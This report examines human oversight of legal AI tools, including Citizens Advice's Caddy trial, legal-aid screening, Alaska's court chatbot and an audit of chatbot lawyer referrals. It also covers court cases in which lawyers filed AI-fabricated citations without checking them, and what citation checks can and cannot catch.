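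An adviser's correction can also become wrong when the law changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 51% cited law that had since changed. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment from the social security fund. The court refused because the statute did not name siblings as heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them. If an adviser had corrected the system in 2014 to answer that siblings cannot claim, the correction would have been accurate for a year or so, after which the system would have wrongly told siblings that they could not claim money they were owed.

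Some amendments to a statute affect the models' answers much more than others. Researchers gave 13 models the current text of a statute instead of the one in force when the court decided. Scores fell by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 when the amendment had changed the rule, but did not fall when it had changed only the wording. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the rule. One amendment to Thailand's bankruptcy law changed little more than a cross-reference, but it removed a group of buyers from the rule's protection.

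Training makes outdated law harder to correct. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, three chatbots scored 80% to 100% on settled questions about forming a contract in India, but 50% to 70% on questions about the 2018 amendments and related changes. Only ten questions covered those changes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An expert's correction can also become outdated quickly. In 2022, India's Supreme Court held that the amendments did not apply to earlier contracts, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024. If a lawyer had corrected a chatbot in 2023 to match the ruling, the correction would have been right at the time but outdated after the recall.

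A service can limit the harm from outdated corrections by storing each one with its date, the adviser's reason and the section of the statute it depends on. When that section changes, someone can look up the affected corrections and decide whether they still hold. If a model has already been trained on an outdated correction, the service would have to override the old rule with a new note, then test whether the model follows the note.

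## Advice services in which staff check the AI's answers

Citizens Advice in England and Wales uses an AI drafting tool called Caddy, and supervisors check its answers before clients hear them. It is the best-documented service of this kind. A randomized trial found that advisers with Caddy got answers faster and felt more confident. The trial didn't show whether clients got more accurate advice, and no independent check of the approved answers appears to have been published.

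### From an adviser's question to the client

Before Caddy, trainee advisers with a difficult case asked a supervisor over chat. Demand grew, experienced supervisors were scarce, and clients waited longer. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the routine that replaced this:

1. The adviser types a question about the client's problem into the chat software she already uses.
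2. Caddy searches two websites, GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any comments and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.
4. After a thumbs up, the adviser sees the draft along with the comments. After a thumbs down, she sees the supervisor's comments instead, according to *Introducing Caddy*.
5. The adviser explains the answer to the client in her own words.

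Two people can therefore catch a mistake. The supervisor usually knows more law, but only the adviser has spoken to the client. If Caddy drafted an answer about our tenant's deposit and counted the 30 days from May 31, the supervisor could confirm the 30-day rule and still miss the wrong start date. The adviser might catch it if the tenant had told her about the June 20 letter.

### What the trial measured

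The trial ran for four to six weeks in six local offices and compared advisers who had Caddy with a control group who didn't. UKAuthority reports that the results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used the tool. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. DSIT words the second result more strongly, saying that advisers were 1.5 times more likely to resolve client issues. But an adviser can believe she has resolved a problem when she has given the client the wrong deadline, so these self-reports don't measure whether the advice was accurate.

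Approved answers came back in about four minutes. Stanford Justice Innovation puts the earlier response time at ten minutes. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) instead measures the average length of a phone call, which fell from eight minutes to four. Clients benefit from either reduction, but the four-minute response time includes drafting the answer, waiting for a supervisor and her check. She has time to open a link or two, but not to research an unfamiliar question.

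In the same trial, 80% of drafts needed no revision. The adviser could use the supervisor's comments to revise the other 20%. The published figure doesn't separate drafts that misstated the law from drafts that were incomplete or badly worded.

### Why an approval rate is not an accuracy rate

Stanford Justice Innovation presents the 80% approval rate as meaning that Caddy answers correctly eight times out of ten. That would follow only if supervisors approved every correct draft and no wrong ones. An approval rate depends on both the supervisors and the AI, so very different services can have the same rate. In this invented example, each service produces 1,000 drafts.

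| | Careful supervisors | Hurried supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 850 | 700 |
| Wrong drafts | 150 | 300 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 140 | 150 |
| Drafts approved | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong drafts among those approved | 10 (about 1%) | 150 (about 19%) |

Both services could report that supervisors approved 80% of drafts, even though nearly one in five of the second service's approved answers is wrong. The approval rate would also rise to 100% if supervisors got tired and began approving everything.

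Specialists would have to research a random sample of the questions themselves, without seeing the supervisor's decisions, to measure how accurate the approved answers were. Because the trial had a control group, the same specialists could also have graded the advice that clients got from advisers with and without Caddy. Grading the unedited drafts as well would have shown how accurate the AI was on its own, which most legal trials don't measure.

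i.AI, the government unit that helped develop Caddy, does publish evaluations of other tools. Its *Site Map* from July 2026 lists five, four of them on a tool for analyzing responses to public consultations, but none on Caddy.

### Vague questions and waiting for supervisors

The pilot exposed three problems, and the fixes that Citizens Advice considered would change who checks what.

Caddy gave worse answers when advisers asked vague or incomplete questions. As in other underspecified consultations, the AI may lack facts it needs, here either because the client left them out or because the adviser knew them but did not type them in. The team planned to train advisers to write better questions and to have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

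The two websites also had gaps, especially on specialized welfare and debt cases. Adding sources would help with those cases, but someone would have to keep the new material up to date.

Some advisers didn't want to wait for a supervisor in low-risk cases, so Citizens Advice looked at letting experienced advisers approve Caddy's answers themselves. This would free supervisors for harder questions, and an experienced adviser can check a benefit rate against GOV.UK as well as a supervisor can. But advisers often ask Caddy because they don't know the answer, which is when they are least able to notice a mistake. They may also misjudge which cases are low-risk. For example, a question about a deposit can seem routine even when the deadline depends on a letter.

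The team also wanted to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that could go out without review, and perhaps to let clients use Caddy directly for basic questions. Specialists could check each stored answer far more thoroughly than a supervisor can check a draft during a call. But they would be checking only the statement of the law, so an answer could still be wrong for a particular client. The bank could safely include "Your landlord has 30 days from when you gave him your new address in writing", but not "Your landlord is late", because that depends on when the client gave him the address.

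### Caddy's design now

In early 2025, Citizens Advice stated as a principle that a supervisor must review every AI-generated answer. The official description has since changed. In September 2026, *Building better frontline services* said that Caddy shows where each answer comes from and "routes responses for human checks when needed," but it gave no criteria for when a check is needed. The code that DSIT's incubator publishes has also become a general tool for searching a collection of documents and answering questions from it. Its listed features don't include supervisor approval, although a service could add it.

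More than 40 local offices now use Caddy, over 70 are on the waiting list, and the aim is to reach all 250. Advisers give the tool a 90% approval rating. This figure measures their opinion of the tool, so it can't be compared with the earlier 80%, which was the share of drafts that needed no revision.

Checking only some answers may be sensible because, as the error arithmetic earlier showed, a reviewer who sees only the doubtful drafts can do more good than one who sees them all, if the doubtful ones can be reliably identified. But supervisors in the trial saw every answer, so its results can't show how well the newer arrangement works.

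### Deciding who qualifies for legal aid

US legal-aid programs have to turn many people away, and applicants may wait on the phone for hours to learn whether they qualify. Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, tested a tool that lets Missouri tenants check whether they are likely to qualify before they join the queue. The tenant describes the problem, and a language model compares it with the local program's rules. The tool then shows either a follow-up question or whether the tenant probably qualifies.

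Programs' rules for taking cases vary widely. One Missouri program lists 12 grounds for taking a housing case, and only one of the programs takes deposit disputes. Steenhuis and Westermann wrote 16 scenarios, decided the right first response under each of three programs' rules, and tested eight models on the 48 combinations. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, gave the expected response in 39. Its F1 score was 0.94 on the longest and most detailed rules and lowest, at 0.69, on the Missouri program with 12 grounds.

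All eight models have since been overtaken, but the study is still useful for the way it treats errors. The researchers wrote the models' instructions mainly to avoid turning away people who qualified. Across 384 responses, the errors fell out like this:

| Error | Number | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an unnecessary question | 83 | The tenant spends another minute on the form |
| Accepting a tenant who doesn't qualify | 49 | Staff turn her down at the full interview |
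| Turning away a tenant wrongly | 3 | She may never call |

More than a third of the tool's responses were wrong, but it could still be safe to use because staff interview everyone it accepts and can correct those mistakes. If the tool wrongly denies a tenant and she gives up, staff have no chance to correct the error. The tool gives her the program's phone number and warns that the AI may be mistaken, but the study involved no real applicants, so it didn't measure how many would call after a denial.

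GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the expected response nine times, and in two of those cases the researchers were wrong. They had overlooked that in Kansas City, a tenant at risk of eviction qualifies even before the landlord goes to court. A service that graded its AI only against staff decisions would have counted both answers as AI errors.

A managing attorney at one of the programs also reviewed 11 simulated conversations. The attorney thought the tool reached the right result in eight and missed useful follow-up questions in seven, but still gave it full marks for satisfaction. Steenhuis and Westermann suggest that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide whether to take a case, while the tool only had to decide whether a person should hear the case.

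### Sending people to the right kind of lawyer

*On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) covers follow-up questions in FETCH, a system that the Oregon State Bar is using to match people with lawyers. Several language models propose questions, and another merges them and simplifies the wording.

To test FETCH, the researchers wrote 200 scenarios in which one hidden fact should change the kind of lawyer a person needs. Someone might write that they hurt their knee, which sounds like a personal injury claim, without mentioning that it happened while stocking shelves at work. If FETCH asked a question that the hidden fact would answer, it received the fact and chose the kind of lawyer again.

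| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| No question brought out the fact | 62 (31%) |
| The fact came out and FETCH chose the right category | 90 (45%) |
| The fact came out and FETCH still chose the wrong category | 48 (24%) |

Steenhuis and Harvey emphasize a more favorable comparison. In the 138 scenarios where the fact came out, asking questions corrected 18 wrong choices and made four right ones wrong. Steenhuis and Harvey count another 26 as neutral because FETCH kept a category that had fit the opening message. But the new fact was supposed to change the category, so these are misses for the client, and the study's own accuracy figure of 65% includes them as errors.

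The researchers deliberately made every scenario tricky, so the 45% figure does not estimate everyday performance. Some of the wrong categories would still lead to a lawyer who could help the client or at least redirect them. The lawyer who takes the call would then correct the system's mistake, though the client would lose time.

FETCH's performance varied widely by subject. It asked a useful question in all 20 scenarios that depended on whether a drunk-driving problem was a criminal or licensing matter, but in only two of the 20 that involved domestic violence. In one of the domestic violence scenarios, a person wanted to separate from a partner and hadn't mentioned that the partner had cut off access to their bank account. Specialists recommend screening for abuse in every family case because people often don't bring it up. A fixed set of questions for family cases would probably work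 better than letting a model choose what to ask, and Steenhuis and Harvey are considering one.

Seven state bar employees found other faults in a 90-minute session. Some questions used legal abbreviations, and others asked for something the person had already said. The researchers rewrote the instructions twice in response. A language model that graded the results passed 84% of the question sets after the first rewrite and 90% after the second. An experienced attorney who compared 146 pairs preferred the first rewrite by 79 to 64 and mostly disliked both. A gap that small could be chance, but it doesn't support the AI grader's higher pass rate for the second rewrite.

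Replacing one of the cheap models with the stronger GPT-5 apparently improved the questions more. The staff said they were very happy with the change, which would add about $300 a year to the bar's costs. So far, the evidence for the improvement is mainly their impression.

### Testing a court chatbot before launch

Alaska's courts did most of their human checking before launching the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), the project was planned for three months but took more than 15, largely because of the work needed to get the answers right. In one test, AVA suggested looking for legal help through the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although the state has no law school.

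Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that the courts' legal team had prepared question-and-answer pairs from its own documents for AVA to use, but AVA still sometimes inferred incorrect legal rules. The team wrote 91 test questions, then cut the list to 16 because it took people too long to review the answers. The 16 included questions AVA had previously got wrong, complicated questions, and basic questions that users would probably ask often.

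A list like that is good for noticing when an old fault comes back after a model update, but it is too short to establish that a chatbot is reliable. Even if the 16 questions were a random sample of what people ask and AVA answered them all correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. With 91 questions, all answered correctly, that limit would be about 3%.

The AI itself cost only about 11 cents for 20 questions under one setup. The main expense was people's time, and it will continue after the launch because the team expects to recheck AVA whenever the underlying model changes. The courts also lowered their goal. They had wanted AVA to do the work of their self-help center's staff, but Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, said they weren't confident that a chatbot could.

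AVA opened in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. Nobody reviews an answer before the user sees it. On its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page, the Alaska Court System tells people to check each answer against the court web pages linked below it. The last check is therefore left to the user, who may be grieving and has probably never dealt with probate before. The court keeps transcripts and says outside organizations may audit them and publish a report. An audit would come too late to help the people in the transcripts, but it could measure AVA's accuracy on real users' questions.

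British Columbia's legal-information chatbot, Beagle Plus, became much more accurate after its developers added manual legal oversight, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory. The developers also improved how the chatbot finds its sources, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the oversight.

### How often general chatbots mention a lawyer

With a general chatbot, an expert gets involved only if the user finds one, perhaps because the chatbot suggested it. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots make that suggestion in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. They took 65 court cases about people who got legal help from someone without a license, on matters such as deportation and foreclosure. They rewrote each case as a conversation in which the user makes three requests, and ran the conversations through 23 chatbot models released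 between 2023 and October 2026.

Of the 26,910 responses, 81% mentioned seeing a lawyer or a legal-aid organization, but only 61.5% clearly told the user to do so rather than listing it as an option. The share that mentioned it at all ranged from 38.8% for OpenAI's chat-latest, the newest model in the audit, to 96% for a small 2024 Google model.

Escher and colleagues conclude that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but their evidence is weak. If release dates made no difference, a decline this strong would still appear about 8% of the time. They have much stronger evidence that newer models are more likely to give the kind of specific advice that courts reserve for lawyers. Across all models, 58% of responses contained such advice.

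Four attorneys read 40 of the conversations and found mistakes that a lawyer might have prevented by asking more questions. The chatbots didn't ask people who had been in car accidents about possible neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only their broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots suggested legal steps such as bankruptcy without asking whether the person could afford to keep the house.

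The audit counted recommendations, so it can't show how many users would follow them or could afford to. In 22 of the 23 models, mentions of a lawyer also became less common after the user's first message, typically by about 13 percentage points. The chatbot might tell our tenant to contact legal aid when she first asks about her deposit, but not when she later asks it to write the letter accusing her landlord of missing the deadline.

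## Why required lawyer review has missed errors in court filings

Lawyers who sign a court filing must check it, whether or not they used AI to write it. In most of the best-documented failures of 2026, nobody responsible for the check opened the cited source before the filing went to court. The rules make someone responsible for the check but specify little about what it must include.

### What the rules ask for

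Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position, as far as she knows after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 similarly lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. Neither specifies whether a lawyer must read every cited case or when she can rely on a colleague's check.

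Some judges have added their own orders. A Texas chief judge reminded everyone who signs a filing that they are responsible for its contents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* went further. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it required a man who had cited false authorities to identify the parts of a filing that AI had created and confirm that they had "undergone a human review for accuracy and completeness." That wording would cover both careful legal research and a quick read.

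English law is more specific about sources. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court said that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation database or the official law reports. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The court did not say how much of a junior colleague's checking a supervisor must repeat.

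England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) dealt with the problem partly by limiting what one law firm's AI may do. In 2025 it authorized Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. The system may not propose case law, the client must approve each step, and named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces. The ban on proposing case law prevents one kind of error without relying on a reviewer to spot it. But in its announcement, the SRA didn't specify how much of the output a solicitor must read or what error rate would be too high.

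Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Legal AI counts as high-risk if it helps courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is used similarly in arbitration or other out-of-court dispute resolution. A law firm's research tool or a chatbot that advises our tenant isn't covered. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as those in courts and arbitration.

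### What the count of court decisions can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It contained 1,598 decisions on June 9, 2026, including 1,115 from the US and 59 from the UK, according to Goodman in the Law Gazette. By mid-November the total had passed 2,000, according to Hicks. Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800, or roughly 40%, involve licensed lawyers.

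The database shows that the problem is common enough to trouble courts in many countries, but it can't show how often lawyers' review fails, because it doesn't include the total number of filings lawyers prepared with AI. 800 bad filings would be fewer than one in a thousand if that total were a million, but one in 25 if it were 20,000. Without a similar total for people who represent themselves, the 40% doesn't show whether lawyers are more careful.

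The count also leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that no judge or opponent noticed, so nobody can use it to calculate the share of errors that review removes. The increase since June could come from more careless filings, more use of AI, or judges who have learned what to look for. Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern, by almost ten months in one Delaware case.

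Mistakes outside court are even less visible. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told Goodman that opponents tend to expose false citations in litigation, whereas an error in a contract may stay hidden until the parties have a dispute. An error in an advice service's letter to our tenant's landlord could also go unnoticed, since the landlord may not have a lawyer to check it.

### An invented rule that passed three lawyers

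The fullest record of a failed review comes from a High Court case in London. The law firm Pinsent Masons asked the court to transfer the cases of an insolvency practitioner who was changing firms and to release him from liability. The judge asked what power he had to release a liquidator. The firm quoted rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules as expressly granting that power. The rule exists, but an AI tool had invented the quoted text. Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, pieced together what happened from the lawyers' messages and 59 pages of AI chats.

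A recently qualified associate had asked the tool, which the firm was piloting, exactly what the rule said. The reply included the invented text and a recommendation to check it on the government's legislation website. The associate sent the text to a senior associate without mentioning the AI or the recommendation. The senior associate had looked for such a power before and found none, but she assumed her colleague had found something she had missed. Ten days later, the junior associate had the AI draft the letter to the court.

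| March 30, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soon after noon | The associate sends the draft to the senior associate and the partner |
| 1:10 p.m. | The partner replies that it looks "good to go" |
| 2:10 p.m. | The senior associate approves it after a cursory look, because the partner has already checked it |
| 2:27 p.m. | The associate asks the AI for the rule's exact words again, and the reply again recommends checking the website |
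| 2:42 p.m. | The AI's last reply recommends verifying the text or at least not presenting it as a quotation |
| 2:51 p.m. | The associate files the letter without quotation marks, but still in italics after the words "which provides as follows" |

Anyone who looked up the rule would have seen the problem. The judge looked it up because he knew this area of law and the text in the application surprised him. He handles such applications alongside his other work, and no opposing party was there to object, so he might have missed the invented text if it had been less surprising.

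The chats also show that asking an AI to confirm its own answer does little to help. When the associate asked where the quotation came from, the AI wrongly attributed it to the associate's message. After the court pointed out that the quotation didn't exist, the AI attributed it to a different paragraph of the same rule. It gave the right answer only when the associate pasted in the whole rule. It then replied that the words appeared nowhere in the rule and recommended telling the court.

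The firm's second letter instead described the invented text as a summary of several real provisions, an explanation the AI had written at the associate's request. The senior associate checked that the letter described those provisions accurately, but not whether they could have led anyone to the invented text.

Both supervisors accepted that they should have checked the first letter properly and told the court they hadn't known the associate was using AI. The associate gave no evidence. Mullen made no final findings about any of the lawyers and left the investigation to the SRA, to which the firm had already reported itself.

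### Both sides cite cases that don't exist

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, the two sides cited six nonexistent cases between them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of June 8, 2026, describes much the same failure on each side. A lawyer from another state prepared the filing with AI and didn't verify the citations. A local lawyer, whose duties under the court's rules included taking responsibility for the case, let their signature go on the filing without checking it.

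The plaintiff's local lawyer had discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague but hadn't looked at the citations. The city's local lawyer hadn't seen the filings, because he had earlier allowed his colleague to add his signature to documents he hadn't read. The court called the case a "prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp."

The city's lead lawyer had several reasons to check the software's output. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify it, and most of her professional courses in 2025 had covered AI. She first said the software was built for the states where her firm usually worked, which didn't include Mississippi. She later told the judge it was meant to cover the region, but the judge didn't believe her.

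She also argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were not. The court gave her no credit for this. But a legal conclusion can be right even if the citation for it is fabricated, so the number of fabricated citations doesn't measure how often the legal advice was wrong.

Each side had reason to look up the other's cases, since exposing a fake one would have damaged its opponent. But it was the court that noticed the cases couldn't be found, and its order records no complaint from either side. Lawyers therefore can't be relied on to catch an opponent's fake citations, particularly when they aren't checking their own.

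After the court demanded an explanation, the plaintiff's local lawyer had every citation in her side's filings checked. The check found a fabricated quotation and several misstatements of law that the court hadn't listed. She could have ordered the same check before signing.

### A correction that only removed the quotation marks

In January 2026, the plaintiffs in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, filed a brief that a lawyer had revised with AI. Five days later, the other side reported that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs filed a corrected version the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that the corrected version had removed quotation marks but still misstated what the cases said.

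The corrected brief claimed that Delaware courts recognize that fiduciaries, people who manage something on another's behalf, usually have a financial stake aligned with the business they serve. It cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, which is a real decision but concerned the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. A lawyer who only searched for the case by name would have found it and missed the error.

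The lawyer first blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review. Will replied that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, much less to an AI program. Markus Brinsa writes in the blog post *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that a junior lawyer had also worked on the citation check. The lawyer who signed the brief didn't verify the authorities himself or recheck the citations after their review.

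*Leiske* is harder to classify than the Mississippi case because somebody did some checking. The junior staff may have missed the errors, or their changes may never have reached the final brief. Will asked about both the instructions and the edits when she ordered the lawyer to explain himself. The timing of the AI revision could also matter, because a citation check can't catch errors that AI adds afterward.

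The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa reports that the court ordered him to pay $2,500 in November but spared the firm, which had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. He already led training on the subject, so the court saw no point in sending him on another course, and lack of knowledge plainly didn't cause the errors.

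### Why several reviewers can amount to one

Adding reviewers helps only if each one checks the work themselves. Suppose each of three lawyers would catch 80% of false citations. If they check independently, all three miss a given false citation 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If the second and third trust the first, it gets through 20% of the time. At Pinsent Masons, the partner accepted the associate's quotation without checking it, and the senior associate then relied on the partner.

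Longer chains of review have failed in the same way. In a case about the company IBSpot.com, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that a senior New York lawyer hadn't read the cases cited in a memorandum by a lawyer she supervised before she asked a local colleague to sign and file it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated or misrepresented authorities. Each lawyer may have assumed from the others' signatures that someone had checked the authorities.

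Lack of time makes this reliance tempting. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two. A lawyer in his position may not have time to read every cited case, but he could check that the cases exist, ask who has read them or refuse to sign.

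Lack of time is a weaker explanation at Pinsent Masons. The firm took ten days to answer the judge's first question, and checking one paragraph of one rule takes a few minutes. The associate instead spent about fifteen minutes that afternoon asking the AI about the quotation. The supervisors didn't know they were reading AI output, so the automation-bias experiments described earlier don't readily explain their misplaced trust. They trusted a colleague, as they might have done before AI existed. But with AI, a junior lawyer could now produce a convincing false rule without intending to deceive anyone.

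### What software can check and what needs a reader

The errors in these filings call for different checks.

| Question | What can answer it | Error it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | A citation lookup | The six nonexistent cases in Mississippi |
| Do the quoted words appear in the source? | A text search of the source | The invented insolvency rule and the fabricated quotations in the first *Leiske* brief |
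| Has a later court overturned the decision? | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | None of those described here |
| Does the source support the point? | Someone who reads the source | The claim about *Perconti* in the corrected *Leiske* brief |
| Is the explanation true? | Someone who finds out what happened | Pinsent Masons' second letter |

Lawyers can now run a first check on their citations for free with a lookup tool from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that Hicks writes for. The tool takes one citation at a time, but software developers can use a version that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations and flags any it can't find. A flag doesn't prove that a citation is fabricated, because no collection contains every decision, but lawyers can check the flagged citations first. Free Law Project is also building a free citator, a service that lawyers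 otherwise get through paid research subscriptions.

Removing quotation marks makes an error harder for software to find. A program can search a decision for a quoted sentence and report that it isn't there. A paraphrase has no exact words to search for, so someone has to judge whether the decision supports it. The lawyers in London and Delaware both removed the quotation marks but left the false claim in place.

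Suppose our tenant's adviser writes that the deposit statute "gives the landlord 30 days from the day you moved out." A text search would show that these words aren't in the statute. If the adviser leaves out the quotation marks, only a person who reads the statute will notice that the 30 days start when the tenant provides a new address.

Fixing fake citations would still leave real cases cited for points they don't support. A language model could do some of the reading needed to find them. The AI at Pinsent Masons recognized the invented text once it had the real rule, and a model could likewise compare each sentence of a brief with the decision it cites. But models also make mistakes about holdings, as Demir's experiment showed, so a firm would need to know how many misstatements such a checker misses before relying on it.

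Some errors don't concern citations. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief could be accurate, so only a lawyer who knows the case would notice the mistake.

### Whether review works when lawyers do it

Defenders of lawyer review can fairly say that people skipped it in these cases. The judge in London found the invented rule by looking it up, the other side in *Leiske* found the errors within five days, and the Mississippi audit found problems that the court hadn't listed. In each case an ordinary check worked once somebody did it. This supports keeping the duty to verify and suggests that courts and firms should do more to ensure the check happens.

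However, court records probably make this argument look stronger than it is. Citing a nonexistent case is an embarrassing error that is easy to prove, so it leads to a hearing. If a lawyer reads a long decision and misunderstands a subtle point, the judge may reject the lawyer's argument without asking whether AI was involved. The records therefore contain many skipped checks and few honest checks that failed, one of which involved the second Pinsent Masons letter.

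Firms' policies haven't ensured that lawyers check AI-assisted work. Pinsent Masons required a qualified person to check it, and the Delaware firm and the Texas firm of the city's lead lawyer in the Mississippi case had similar rules. Firms whose policies worked wouldn't appear in these records, so the cases don't prove that policies are useless. But they are a reason to ask for evidence that someone did the check, such as a copy of the cited passage beside each claim. A supervisor can look at that in seconds and easily notice if it's missing.

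### Whether sanctions deter

The sanctions can be severe, which gives lawyers who know about them a strong reason to check citations. The Mississippi court barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing before it for two years and fined one $2,500 and the other $3,500. It removed both local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each. A few days earlier, a US appeals court had suspended two immigration lawyers who had defended fabricated authorities as typing errors, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

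Some lawyers continued to make these errors after an apology or a warning. The plaintiff's lead lawyer in Mississippi apologized at a hearing on January 20, 2026. On March 16 and 18, she filed two documents with nonexistent authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April. The Daily Record (2026) describes two partners at a Maryland firm who filed briefs with fake AI-generated quotations a few months after similar mistakes in Washington, D.C., had brought a warning of sanctions. The partners have since told the court that they will stop using an AI tool to revise documents that contain case citations.

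These repeat offenders show that a threat doesn't always make lawyers check their filings, even when a judge makes it in person. But they are little evidence of how other lawyers responded, since those who read the news and started checking never appear in Charlotin's database. The database's growth doesn't show whether threats work either. If the use of AI in filings tripled while the error rate halved, the number of bad filings would still rise by half.

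Courts also seem to reward lawyers more clearly for admitting an error than for taking care to avoid one. A federal judge in Delaware, Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026), declined to sanction a lawyer who understood how serious it was to have filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review. Mullen wrote that he might have taken no further action if Pinsent Masons had explained the first letter honestly. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) explains that the senior lawyer in the IBSpot.com case had to pay $4,000, partly because she had fired her subordinate instead of taking responsibility. Such leniency toward candor encourages lawyers to correct the record quickly, which limits the harm, but it may also slightly weaken their incentive to check filings beforehand.

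None of these records measures how error rates change after a sanction. To find out, researchers could take random samples of lawyers' filings from before and after a well-publicized sanction, look up every citation, and compare the change with that in a similar court without such a sanction. Lawyers would also have to read a smaller sample of the cited cases, because looking up citations wouldn't identify lawyers who had learned to confirm that a case exists but still hadn't read it.
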